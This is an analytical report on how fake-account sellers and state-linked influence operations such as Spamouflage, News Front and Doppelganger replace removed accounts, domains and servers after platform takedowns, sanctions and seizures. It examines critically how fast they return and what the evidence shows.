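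Delivery times come closest to a direct measure of replacement. Providers delivered about 96% of the ordered engagement within 72 hours in 2024, but only 76.5% in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slower delivery as a sign of better defenses. They may be right, but providers might also spread out orders on purpose to make the engagement look more natural, which would make the delay a form of evasion. The change in providers could also have contributed.

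Providers often had no need to replace the accounts that platforms removed, because customers whose posts kept the likes they had paid for had no reason to ask for a refund. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts, but 70% of the fake engagement on the posts remained after four weeks. Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts, and all of the engagement remained. X did better, with 43% remaining.

TikTok's result on this measure is uncertain because the report gives two figures for the remaining engagement, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in the table. The 2024 figure was 99.85%, so TikTok improved by either 17 or 32 percentage points. The text also places TikTok among the weaker platforms, which fits only the higher figure. At 68.13%, TikTok would have been ahead of both Facebook and VKontakte.

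Payment records suggest that the providers stayed in business after removals increased, at least at first. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced cryptocurrency payments to several of them for the study. One had received 1,307 payments worth about $124,000 since July 2023, the most recent on 30 October 2025, the day of the analysis.

### What phone verification adds to the cost

Many platforms now ask for a phone number at sign-up, and a separate group of vendors sells phone verifications. They use banks of SIM cards to receive the platform's text message, then pass the code to the customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

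Prices differ far more between countries than between the large social networks. Over the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. By platform, the worldwide average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and 11 cents for TikTok.

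The price of phone verification has risen little, if at all, in twelve years. Thomas and colleagues saw phone verifications advertised at 10 to 15 cents each for very large orders and 25 cents for smaller ones. For the largest networks, a phone check still adds about 10 cents to the price of an account.

When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the gap comes from the kind of number. Many platforms now reject virtual numbers, which vendors can buy cheaply by the thousand, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If a vendor charges for failures, a 21% success rate makes each working account cost nearly five times the listed price. The platforms' rejections may therefore raise the cost of replacing accounts in a way an index of listed prices does not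 capture.

An operator can also avoid expensive countries if the platform does not show where an account comes from. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. It found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered with a Russian number can comment on an American election and few readers will notice. The team suspects that influence operations caused the price rises, although other buyers may also want more local numbers before an election.

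That difference suggests that showing an account's country of origin would slow replacement more than adding another text-message verification. X began showing account locations in late 2025, but the Cambridge team notes that many vendors already sell ways around such labels.

Governments have also tried to cut the supply of phone numbers. In September 2025, after Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped offering Russian verifications but kept selling those of other countries. A month later, police from several European countries broke up a network that rented out phone numbers. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests, and Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* quotes Europol's count of 40,000 active SIM cards seized. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken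 apart* links the network to more than 49 million accounts.

The index records prices daily, so it could show how long other vendors took to fill the gap. But the Cambridge team's published analysis stops in July 2025, too early to cover either event.

### Accounts made in advance

Merchants can create replacement accounts before platforms remove the old ones. The median account Thomas and colleagues bought had been in stock for 31 days. A few merchants registered accounts to order and delivered them less than a day old, while one sold accounts with a median age of 323 days. Customers value older accounts because platforms require stronger evidence before disabling them.

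Keeping a stock of fake accounts carried little risk before the mass suspension. Twitter had caught only 8% of the dormant accounts the researchers bought, because it mostly checked for abusive activity, and dormant accounts aren't active. The suspension rate depended on how the merchant had registered the accounts. Twitter suspended 57% of those from sellers on Fiverr, a site for small freelance jobs, who took little care to keep their accounts from looking related, but only 5% of those from merchants with their own web stores.

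Operators who stockpile accounts prepare for removals in advance, so the measured replacement time is close to zero even if the spares took months to accumulate. Stockpiling also makes later sign-up checks less effective, because they don't apply to accounts that already exist.

Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, described such a case on 30 January 2026. He wrote that the Chinese government was flooding X's search results with pornography during political unrest, to keep people in China from finding news. When a user asked how this could continue after X had restricted registration, Bier replied that the government had 5 to 10 million accounts "registered before I locked down signup", as quoted in Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest*. For comparison, Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* describes a sweep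 against automated replies, announced by Bier, that removed 42,000 accounts. That would be less than 1% of even the smaller figure.

Very little public evidence supports Bier's claim. According to The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*, he made it in a reply on X, and the company released no data, identified no accounts and did not explain how it arrived at the number.

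The attribution to the Chinese government is also open to doubt. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found more than a thousand spam accounts in Chinese-language searches in May 2024. Their gambling advertisements led to what looked like working gambling sites, so at least some of the spam had a commercial purpose. X may well have found millions of old accounts in reserve, but outsiders can't check the number or whether one operator controls them all.

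X's next disclosure, on 27 August 2026, gave outsiders slightly more to examine. The company announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centers in the United States. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X did not name the operator or explain what the other accounts were doing.

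Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*).

The posts spanned a few days, and X stopped the accounts quickly but didn't announce the network until about seven months later. X has not said that the silent accounts were spares, but if they were, the operator had about a thousand in reserve for each account that posted about data centers.

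Even a large reserve of accounts is vulnerable if they come from the same software or supplier, because such accounts tend to share traces. A defender who recognizes the traces can remove the spares along with the accounts in use. Twitter removed merchants' spare accounts this way in 2013. In 2019 it also suspended a network of about 200,000 accounts linked to China before they became "substantially active" (Zhang, 2026, *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*). An operator can reduce this risk by buying from several unrelated suppliers, but Thomas and colleagues found overlaps between merchants, which suggests that suppliers who look unrelated may not be.

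New accounts also start without an audience. Linvill found that at least 59 of the data-center accounts had no engagement, and told Business Insider that "no real humans" had seen the posts. An operator who wants to persuade people gains little from a huge reserve of accounts if the platform suspends each one after two or three posts. But spam that floods search results reaches anyone who searches for the right word, even if the accounts posting it have no followers.

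## How exposed influence operations come back

An exposed operation has to replace more than its accounts. Platforms may have blocked links to its websites, journalists may have named its personas, and researchers may have published its methods. The operator can stop, ignore the exposure, rebuild under new names or move to a platform that won't remove it. Some operators prepare for removal so that it barely interrupts their work.

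*Exposure, Enforcement, and Then What?* (2021), by Riddell, Graf and Foster of Mandiant, then part of the security company FireEye, follows three influence operations after their exposure. It borrows the term "persistence mechanism" from computer security, where it means whatever an intruder does to keep access to a system after the owner tries to cut it off. In an influence operation it can mean new domains, a different platform, disguised accounts or a public denial. The analysts note that some operators close down immediately, but they chose cases in which the operator continued, so the cases show how operators come back but not how often.

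### Three operations exposed in 2020

In December 2020, websites and social media accounts calling themselves "Enemies of the People" published personal information about US officials involved in the presidential election. The FBI blamed Iranian actors, and the sites and many of the accounts soon went offline. In January 2021, a new site appeared that called itself the successor. The published dates give only the months, so the gap was at most two months and may have been much shorter.

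The operators had also changed their methods. The first accounts had advertised their connection to the site, whereas the new ones posed as unrelated individuals and avoided the name, perhaps to escape automated detection. The new site did not depend on a domain name. Its operators denied the FBI's claim, called themselves "American patriots" and asked for donations in bitcoin, possibly to make the site look like a moneymaking scheme. The gap is therefore both a replacement time and a tactic-shift time, because the type of persona changed. Riddell and colleagues had only moderate confidence that the new accounts belonged to a revival of the original campaign. A site's claim to be a successor is weak evidence, since anyone can reuse a name.

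On 5 May 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 140 accounts, Pages and Groups tied to News Front, a pro-Russian outlet based in Crimea, and to a similar site, South Front. Other platforms also suspended News Front accounts and probably restricted links to its sites. News Front then set up mirror sites, which carried its articles at web addresses that hid the connection. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, found eight of them, and Riddell and colleagues found nine more in March 2021. The attribution to News Front is fairly secure because the sites published identical copies of its articles and apparent employees shared the links.

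The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), another research organization, reported on two of the mirror sites in February 2021, nine months after Facebook's announcement. Evasion took at most nine months, since the sites were already running when researchers found them. Facebook then removed the accounts and banned the mirror domains that researchers had identified. *Sophisticated or just persistent?* (Elise Thomas, 2021) reported that News Front was back on Facebook "just months later", using some domains almost identical to the banned ones. News Front needed only new copies of its sites for this second return, because it could reuse the new method from its first.

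The third operation mostly ignored its exposure. The Newsroom for American and European Based Citizens (NAEBC) began in June 2020, posing as a right-leaning news site with at least five invented editors and contributors. On 1 October, Reuters and Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks, reported the FBI's finding that people associated with the Internet Research Agency ran it. Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn had reportedly already removed its accounts. Two smaller platforms, Gab and Parler, left them up, and Gab's chief executive said it was "irrelevant" who ran them.

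NAEBC published more than 30 articles over the next two weeks. One, on 7 October, appeared under the name of a contributor who claimed to have received $75 and asked why it would matter if the money came from St. Petersburg. Some personas changed their profile photos, and most removed NAEBC's name from their profiles. Riddell and colleagues saw no attempt by the operation to return to the three platforms that had removed it.

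NAEBC therefore stopped on some platforms and continued without interruption on others. It already had accounts on Gab and Parler and did not move, so the case gives neither a replacement time nor a tactic-shift time. It does suggest that an operator removed from only some platforms may not need to adapt to get back onto them if the readers it most wants are on a platform that tolerates it.

### A Turkish network that prepared for removal

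Twitter announced in June 2020 that it had removed 7,340 accounts linked to the AKP, Turkey's ruling party. Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, looked for their successors. They started from 13 live accounts that had interacted heavily with the removed ones and posted similar material, then collected the accounts that followed or were followed by those 13. They excluded President Erdoğan and the accounts he followed, nearly all of which belonged to real politicians or organizations. They also excluded accounts created before 2020, which left 7,973.

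They then searched this set for direct replacements, which they called sequels. For each removed account they found the live account with the most similar username. Their measure of similarity works out as

similarity = (combined length − edits) / combined length,

where the edits are the letters one must add or delete to turn one name into the other. For example, "hocaketum" has nine letters and "hocaket" has seven. Deleting two letters turns the first into the second, so the similarity is (16 − 2) / 16 = 0.875.

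A pair qualified on similarity alone if its score exceeded 0.9. A pair scoring above 0.6 qualified if the display names or profile descriptions were also similar, or if both accounts had interacted with at least two of the same users. The 169 pairs that qualified equal about 2% of the removed accounts. The "hocaket" pair is convincing because the two accounts also had nearly identical display names and 11 contacts in common.

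Other pairs may be coincidences. The 7,340 removed accounts and 7,973 live ones formed about 58.5 million possible pairs, and Merhi and colleagues do not report running the same search on unrelated accounts to see how many false matches it produces. The number of possible pairs also affects their comparison between countries. They found 151 sequels between two sets of Chinese accounts that Twitter had released, but only three between two Russian sets, and concluded that the method worked for China but not for Russia. However, the Chinese sets contained 4,301 and 23,750 accounts, and the Russian sets 3,613 and 416, so the Chinese data contained 68 times as many possible pairs. Per million possible pairs, the search found about 1.5 Chinese sequels and 2.0 Russian ones. These rates are not evidence that Chinese operators recreated old accounts more often than Russian ones.

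The accounts' own profiles are better evidence. Among the live accounts, 47 described themselves as replacements. One profile read, in translation, "My old account has been suspended, this is my new account." Another 112 live accounts called themselves backups. So did 68 of the accounts that Twitter removed, which means at least some users had spares before the removal.

The old and new accounts also overlapped in time. Of the 1,426 removed accounts that posted in 2020, all but four last posted in January, five months before Twitter's announcement. That month, removed accounts interacted 530 times with accounts in the live set, mostly by retweeting them. Either Twitter suspended many of the old accounts in January, or the operators had already begun to switch. In both cases, new accounts were active before the old ones had all stopped posting, so the replacement time for these accounts was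 zero or less. The study excluded accounts created before 2020, so it could not detect spares made earlier.

Merhi and colleagues attribute the network's resilience partly to "follow trains", posts that list many users and ask readers to follow them. Many accounts also belonged to named groups whose members retweeted one another. To test how much the network depended on such visible coordination, the researchers redrew their map of interactions without the 915 accounts that openly declared a role or a group. This removed 8% of the accounts and 22% of the links, but the average number of steps between two accounts rose only from 3.53 to 3.63.

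The researchers concluded that operators deliberately used conspicuous accounts to attract followers and discreet ones to hold the network together. The measurements show that the network could survive losing its most conspicuous members, but not that anyone designed it that way. A genuine community of party supporters with a few busy organizers might look the same.

It is also uncertain how many of the live accounts belonged to a state operation. Twitter had suspended 2,454 of them, or 31%, by December 2021, but did not say why. Of the suspended accounts that had posted, a classifier trained on the removed accounts labelled 79% as state-linked, but its published scores imply it also mislabelled about 30% of ordinary Turkish users. The researchers did not select those users for supporting the government, so the classifier may partly detect pro-government opinions rather than state links.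 Merhi and colleagues acknowledge that the live set may include sincere AKP supporters, and that starting from 13 other accounts would have produced a different set. There is good evidence that people quickly rebuilt parts of the network, but weaker evidence that the party directed them.

### Spamouflage and other repeat offenders

Some operations have been removed and have returned so often that no single exposure stands out. The best documented is Spamouflage, a network linked to China that Google calls Dragonbridge and has tracked since 2019. It buys its accounts from bulk sellers. According to Elise Thomas, each exposure leads to a round of bans, after which the campaign replaces the banned accounts "over the following weeks" and posts similar or identical material. She gives no dates for individual rounds.

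The earlier counts in the table below come from Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* and Butler's *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (2024). The later counts are sums of monthly entries in Google's bulletins. The 2025 issues of *TAG Bulletin* give 15,876 channels for the first quarter, 7,735 for the second, 11,514 for the third and 10,100 for the fourth. *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) gives 5,952, and the second-quarter bulletin gives 9,173. These bulletins refer to an "ongoing investigation" into a Chinese network. They don't call it Dragonbridge, but the description fits.

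| Period | Removed by Google | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53,177 YouTube channels | 146 |
| 2023 | Over 57,000 YouTube channels | 156 |
| January to March 2024 | Over 10,000 channels and blogs | 110 |
| 2025 | 45,225 YouTube channels | 124 |
| January to June 2026 | 15,125 YouTube channels | 84 |

Google removed 36% fewer channels in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but the whole decline is due to January 2025, when it removed 11,697. From February to June, removals were 8% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

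Removal counts allow a rough estimate of how long a channel lasted, though they don't measure how quickly the operator replaced it. Google wrote that the operation had "thousands of accounts at any given time". If it kept a steady 5,000 channels in 2022 and lost 146 a day, the average channel lasted about 34 days (5,000 / 146). With 2,000 channels, the average would be about two weeks, and with 10,000, about ten weeks. In each case, the operator would have needed 146 new channels a day to keep its numbers level. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a YouTube account cost 6.7 euro cents in 2025. At that price, replacing all the channels removed in 2022 would have cost only about €3,600.

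Two other operations appear in Google's bulletins for every month from January 2025 to June 2026. One promotes Azerbaijan's government, and the other is linked to a Russian consulting firm that Google does not name. The Russian operation lost 12,629 channels in 2025 and another 2,575 in the first half of 2026. An operation that loses channels every month has either replaced them or kept some that earlier sweeps missed. The bulletins don't show which, because they don't give the channels' creation dates.

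Spamouflage also spreads its accounts across many services. In August 2023, Meta removed thousands of accounts from the campaign, which had targeted more than 50 platforms and which Meta linked to Chinese law enforcement, as Calma reported for The Verge. When one platform removes its accounts, the operation can continue on the others while it replaces them.

Graphika cannot remove accounts itself, but it has documented the Spamouflage network's returns. *The #Americans*, which Graphika published on 30 October 2026, describes three sets of Spamouflage-linked accounts posing as US voters before the midterm elections. Tang (2026) reports in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that one of these accounts appeared to have replaced one that had been removed.

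### Persistence and adaptation

An operator can recover quickly by persisting with the same methods rather than adapting them to get past a countermeasure. Elise Thomas argued in 2021 that Spamouflage and News Front had persisted without significant innovation. Google's 2022 review nevertheless called Dragonbridge "persistent and adaptable" and listed several experiments, including human narrators in place of machine voices, talk shows with a presenter on camera, and animated political cartoons. Butler also cites AI-generated news hosts, which appeared in videos before Taiwan's January 2024 election.

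Both descriptions can be correct, because Thomas was writing mainly about how the operators obtain and use accounts, while Google's list covers the videos. Better videos may attract viewers, but they do not hide that a batch of accounts came from the same seller. Google does not link any of these experiments to a particular removal, so the operators may have been trying to find an audience rather than avoid detection.

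Spamouflage can change its subject within days. In late July 2022, after reports that Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, might visit Taiwan, it began to criticize her. In early August, when China held military drills around the island, it switched to videos urging Taiwan's leaders to surrender. A team this quick could presumably change other habits too, if it had a reason. Riddell and colleagues ask whether quotas and orders from above determine if state operators adapt. They leave the question open, but a team that has to upload a certain number of videos would have little reason to spend time on disguise, which would explain why Spamouflage keeps using methods that platforms know well.

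One change does count as a shift in tactics. In 2023 Mandiant found a small part of the network posing as US residents, copying posts from real users and using follow trains. These accounts drew somewhat more response from apparently real people, mostly on X. The shift became visible about four years after Google began tracking the network, but nobody has tied it to a specific takedown. In October 2026 Graphika found tactics closely resembling those it saw before the 2024 election, so the operation had used the same kind of persona for at least three years.

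Operators with a loyal audience may also have a reason to stay recognizable, since they would lose part of that audience by disguising their accounts thoroughly. The Turkish sequels had familiar names, which helped followers find them but also made them easier for Twitter to find. Most Spamouflage channels had no subscribers, so keeping an audience can't be why they stuck with the same methods.

If an operator returns unchanged, the detector that caught it should work again, as long as someone is still running it. Facebook said it continuously removed accounts connected to earlier networks, yet outside researchers working largely by hand repeatedly found News Front there. Such a return may be better evidence of gaps in enforcement than of the operator's speed.

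### Do takedowns work if the audience stays small?

A platform could argue that how often an operation returns doesn't matter if nobody watches, and Google's figures support this for Spamouflage. Of the channels Google removed in 2022, 58% had no subscribers, and 83% of their videos had fewer than 100 views. In 2023, 80% of the channels had no subscribers, and over 65% of the videos had fewer than 100 views. The network got little engagement, almost all of it from its own accounts.

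But the audience may have been small for other reasons, and Google itself names poor quality as a likely one. The videos had garbled audio and bad translations, and one still contained "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Such videos might have failed even if Google had left them alone. Comparing removed channels with similar ones left online would help separate the effect of removal from that of poor quality, but Google has not reported such a test.

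View counts also measure only one kind of success. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Tang that there was "no chance" of Spamouflage tipping the balance in any real political conversation. He considers it more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts often attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora. The target of a hundred abusive messages may well read them even if nobody else does, so an operation that returns quickly can still do harm.

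An operator may also acquire an audience instead of building one. Graphika found an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog but now posted pro-China and divisive US content. The firm could not tell whether the original operator had sold the account, lost it to a hijacker, or lost control of it some other way. Followers of a culture blog may ignore political posts, but they still give the operator a larger potential audience than a new account would have.

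The reply is therefore reasonable for Spamouflage's videos, although removals probably account for only part of the effect. It is much less convincing for harassment, or for a network like the Turkish one, whose followers look for the replacement accounts.

### When silence is not evidence

Removal counts can make an operation look quieter than it was. Google removed only 105 channels from the Chinese network in November 2025 and then 6,280 in December. The operators may have paused in November, or Google may have removed that month's channels in December.

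A much more public example followed in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, Reform UK and Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party. Six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views between them. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also repeated the claim, according to *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026).

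Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the most common evidence to a genuine chart from Cloudflare, an internet company. On 11 October, automated traffic from Yandex's network was at 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart does not count social media accounts.

Graphika then looked at the accounts themselves and found that 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. Graphika found no notable decline in the other Western communities either. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking ones.

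These figures rule out a mass disappearance, but a small one could go unnoticed. If Russian operators had written 3% of the AfD-related posts and those operators had all stopped, the total would still have looked normal. Tracking known Russian networks directly is a better test. The monitoring company LetsData did this and found that the networks kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, also judged the viral charts misleading, but thought the strikes might still have consequences.

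A researcher who trusted the charts could have mistaken the day Yandex's crawler came back online for the day the Russian accounts returned, and published a replacement time of a few days. Researchers can make the same mistake after a takedown if they rely on a signal that the platform's action or an unrelated outage has changed. DiResta warns that such claims are getting harder to check as outsiders' access to platform data shrinks.

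### How long the returns took

The table lists the dated cases. Most of the times are upper limits.

| Operation | Countermeasure | Response | Time elapsed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies of the People | FBI attribution and suspensions, from December 2020 | New site, promoted by covert personas | At most two months | Replacement time and tactic-shift time |
| News Front, first return | Facebook removal announced May 2020 | Mirror sites that hid the source | At most nine months | Evasion time, including detection lag |
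| News Front, second return | Removal of accounts and mirror domains, 2021 | Near-identical mirror domains | "Just months" | Replacement time |
| NAEBC | Exposure in October 2020, with removal from three platforms | Continued on Gab and Parler | No interruption there | None, since those accounts stayed up |
| Turkish network | Twitter removal announced June 2020 | New accounts, already active in January | Zero or less for some accounts | Replacement time |
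| Spamouflage, restocking | Repeated bans | New bulk accounts, same methods | Weeks | Replacement time |
| Spamouflage, US personas | Removals since 2019 | Accounts posing as US residents, seen in 2023 | About four years | Tactic-shift time, cause unknown |

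## Doppelganger: one operation under repeated enforcement

Doppelganger, the Russian operation named for its copies of news websites, has continued since 2022 even though platforms have blocked its accounts and links daily, two sets of sanctions have named its managers, researchers have exposed its servers, and the US government has seized its domains. It therefore shows how the same operators respond to different kinds of pressure.

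Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) dates the operation to May 2022 or earlier. Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that investigates internet infrastructure, and the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed it in September 2022, after it had run for at least four months. Meta published its own findings at about the same time, and in December 2022 it named two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency (SDA) and Structura, as the operators.

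### The working parts

The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) describes clones of real outlets, made by SDA and Structura, and invented brands such as Recent Reliable News (RRN), run by ANO Dialog. One clone, a fake Washington Post at washingtonpost.pm, had the newspaper's layout and logo, a real reporter's name and photograph, and menus that linked to the genuine site. Search engines generally did not index the clones, and the clones' front pages were blank, so a reader needed the exact link to an article.

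Those links appeared on social media, where fake profiles posted them in comments and fake or hijacked accounts bought advertisements. According to the affidavit, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, counted more than 160 Facebook Pages that had posted over 600 sponsored items between February and July 2023. That averages about four per Page.

The links rarely led straight to a clone. They usually went through redirect domains, so a platform could block the address it saw without affecting the site behind it. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the commercial research firm Alethea, describes a recent version in which 16 domains sent readers through one filtering page and one redirect server to three clones. An operator can easily replace the domains, but losing the server would break every link.

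Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, BayLfV, analyzed two earlier servers of this kind, one for X and one for Facebook, in *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“*. Both ran Keitaro, a commercial click-tracking program for advertisers, which the operators also used to keep out the platforms' scanners. Between May 2023 and July 2024 they created 7,983 "campaigns", each an entry for one article. Separate teams appear to have handled the two networks, which may help explain why a tactic could disappear from Facebook and continue on X.

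The main countermeasures hit different parts of this system.

| Date | Countermeasure | Part affected | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 onward | Exposure, then daily blocking by Meta | Accounts, Pages and links on Meta's apps | Operators largely stopped posting links and comments there by spring 2024 | About 19 months from exposure (tactic-shift time) |
| July 2023 | EU sanctions | The companies and their managers | Output rose from 1 October | About two months, with no known connection |
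| March 2024 | US sanctions on SDA and Structura | Legal access to US services | No dated change | Unknown |
| 11 July 2024 | Qurium's report on hosting | Redirect servers | A hurried backup | Same day; time to restore service unknown |
| 4 September 2024 | US seizure of 32 domains | Clones and invented brands | Twelve sites under new addresses | About one day (replacement time) |
| October 2026 | Suspensions by X | Automated reply accounts | Not yet known | Unknown |

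### Meta's account of 2024

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first quarter of 2024 (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) lists four things the operators had largely stopped doing on Meta's apps: linking to cloned sites, commenting on other people's posts, presenting their invented brands, and sending readers to outside sites by any route. They still did all four elsewhere on the internet.

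Meta told reporters that the links to clones had stopped in April, according to CyberScoop. Before then, when Meta blocked the lookalike addresses, the operators had fallen back on redirects with long or unrelated addresses, which looked more suspicious and drew fewer clicks. The 19 months in the table therefore cover a series of blocks and partial responses, and Meta does not say how long each response took.

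The operators stopped posting links for at most about four months. Meta's *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) reports that they were posting them again by August, though at a much lower rate. In the roughly three months between the two reports, Meta removed over 5,000 accounts and Pages, or about 55 a day. Buying 5,000 ordinary Facebook accounts would cost about €430 at the average price NATO's researchers found in 2025. Hijacked Pages that can run ads presumably cost more.

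Many of the advertisements now dealt with food or health, and the operators began cloning magazines such as *Cosmopolitan*. One German ad offered cheap recipes. Its link led to a fake *Cosmopolitan* article about the war's effect on food prices if opened in Germany, and to a page of nonsense if opened elsewhere. The operators also tried to confuse Meta's filters by breaking up words with stray punctuation and distorting the colors of their images, which made the ads barely legible. They often told readers to click a link but forgot to include it.

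Meta reports that by late 2024, most of the ads were a few words over an image, with no link. These ads could still spread a slogan, but they couldn't send people to a cloned newspaper site.

### How many ads got through

Meta wrote in August 2024 that it caught most of the ads "before they run or within hours after submission". The difference matters because an ad that runs for six hours may reach thousands of people. BayLfV found that even the most-clicked articles seemed to lose their relevance within 24 hours, so a few hours could be a large part of an ad's useful life. In its 2026 report, Meta made the stronger claim that its systems typically block the ads before anyone sees them.

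Neither report gives a percentage, and the number of ads that people see also depends on how many the operators submit. If a share *p* gets through, an operator who wants *n* ads to run must submit

n / p.

If only 5% of submitted ads run, running 100 ads takes 2,000 submissions. This may explain what Meta calls the operation's "brute force" approach, since it makes little sense to spend time on any one ad when nearly all of them fail.

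Independent counts show that a good deal got through, but they can't be used to test Meta's claim directly. The 600 sponsored posts VIGINUM counted date from 2023, before Meta made the claim, and nobody outside Meta knows how many other ads the company stopped. BayLfV recovered click records for 250 days from 1 November 2023 and found 828,842 clicks, or about 3,300 a day, mostly from Germany, France, the United States and Ukraine. Its summary says the operation reached more than three quarters of a million users, which overstates what the records show because one person can click several times, the total may include bots, and the operators regularly tested their own links. The published total also combines Facebook and X, so it doesn't show how many readers came through Meta's apps.

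BayLfV's records show that the operation as a whole did not shrink when its tactics on Facebook changed. The operators created 337 campaigns in the last week of May 2024, about a month after they had stopped linking to clones on Meta's apps. This was the highest weekly figure in the data. They had created only 30 in the week of 6 to 12 May, which BayLfV suggests was due to the Russian Victory Day holiday. A researcher who saw only that week might have attributed the low figure to Meta's enforcement.

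Meta also had little influence over what happened on other platforms. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany Targeted by the Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign “Doppelgänger”* (2024) found in June that the operators were still copying news sites and had added other formats and distribution routes. Euronews (2025) reports that the nonprofit Alliance4Europe accused X of "knowingly not dealing with illegal content" from the campaign.

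### Servers and domains

Qurium's report of 11 July 2024 showed that the operation was running from large European data centers, through newly created Russian providers. That same day, someone logged in to the Facebook server from an internet address that BayLfV had previously seen used only to manage the X campaigns. The person repeatedly entered a wrong username and password before getting in, then copied the entire system. BayLfV infers that the operators were in a hurry because they expected the hosting company to cut them off.

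Both servers are now offline, and several other European providers also dropped the operation, according to Euronews. The operators had reacted within a day, but BayLfV's data end that month and don't show when the copied system was running again. The security company Recorded Future (2025) reports that SDA typically tried to re-establish its operations "within hours to days" of a takedown or seizure.

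The seizure of the domains rested partly on earlier sanctions. The EU had sanctioned SDA, Structura and ANO Dialog in July 2023, and the United States sanctioned SDA and Structura in March 2024. Activity did not visibly drop after either step, although SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, knew about the US sanctions by early April 2024, according to a relative whom the FBI interviewed. But the US sanctions made it illegal to buy American services on his behalf, so the Justice Department could argue that payments to US domain companies were money laundering and that the domains could be forfeited. The copied trademarks were a second legal ground for seizing some of the clones.

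The department seized 32 domains on 4 September 2024. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacements, all created within a day and some within seconds of one another. They kept the old names but changed the ending, so acrosstheline.press became acrosstheline.cc. The operators also moved their archives, which for RRN went back to March 2022. Over the following weeks, they published at the same pace as before.

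This is the best-dated replacement in Doppelganger's history, but it covers only part of what the government seized. The replacement sites DFRLab names all belong to brands the operation invented. Clones with blank front pages are much harder to find, so how long the operation took to replace its fake Washington Post is unknown. DFRLab also measured the publishing pace from article dates, and an article dated 5 September may have gone online later.

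The operators made almost no effort to disguise the new sites, which used the same Google Analytics identifiers as the old ones. Some still pointed to images on the seized domains. All but one used Namecheap, a US company, so the Justice Department could presumably have seized them on the same grounds. But it would have needed another warrant each time, and its first filing ran to 277 pages with exhibits. The operators could register a new domain in seconds.

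The seizure broke the existing links, so the operators had to spread new ones. DFRLab found no evidence of wide engagement with the new sites on social media, partly because X had suspended many of the accounts that promoted them. DFRLab does not say how much engagement the old sites had, so the seizure's effect on engagement is unclear.

### Spare domains and new campaigns

The operators later prepared domains well in advance. On 12 May 2025, someone registered domains for clones of the French outlets *Le Parisien* and *Le Point* seven seconds apart, and one for a clone of the Israeli site Walla! 90 minutes later. Alethea found them in use in October 2026, 17 months after registration. Like stockpiled accounts, spare domains could cut the time needed to replace a seized domain from a day to almost nothing.

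Alethea attributes the October activity to Doppelganger with high confidence because the accounts, redirects and cloned outlets match earlier waves. More than 50 personas on X, each about a month old, posted once between 7 and 9 October. Over 1,000 other accounts, most of them created on 5 October, then quoted those posts in replies to popular but unrelated conversations. Each did so about once every 14 minutes, or roughly 100 times a day.

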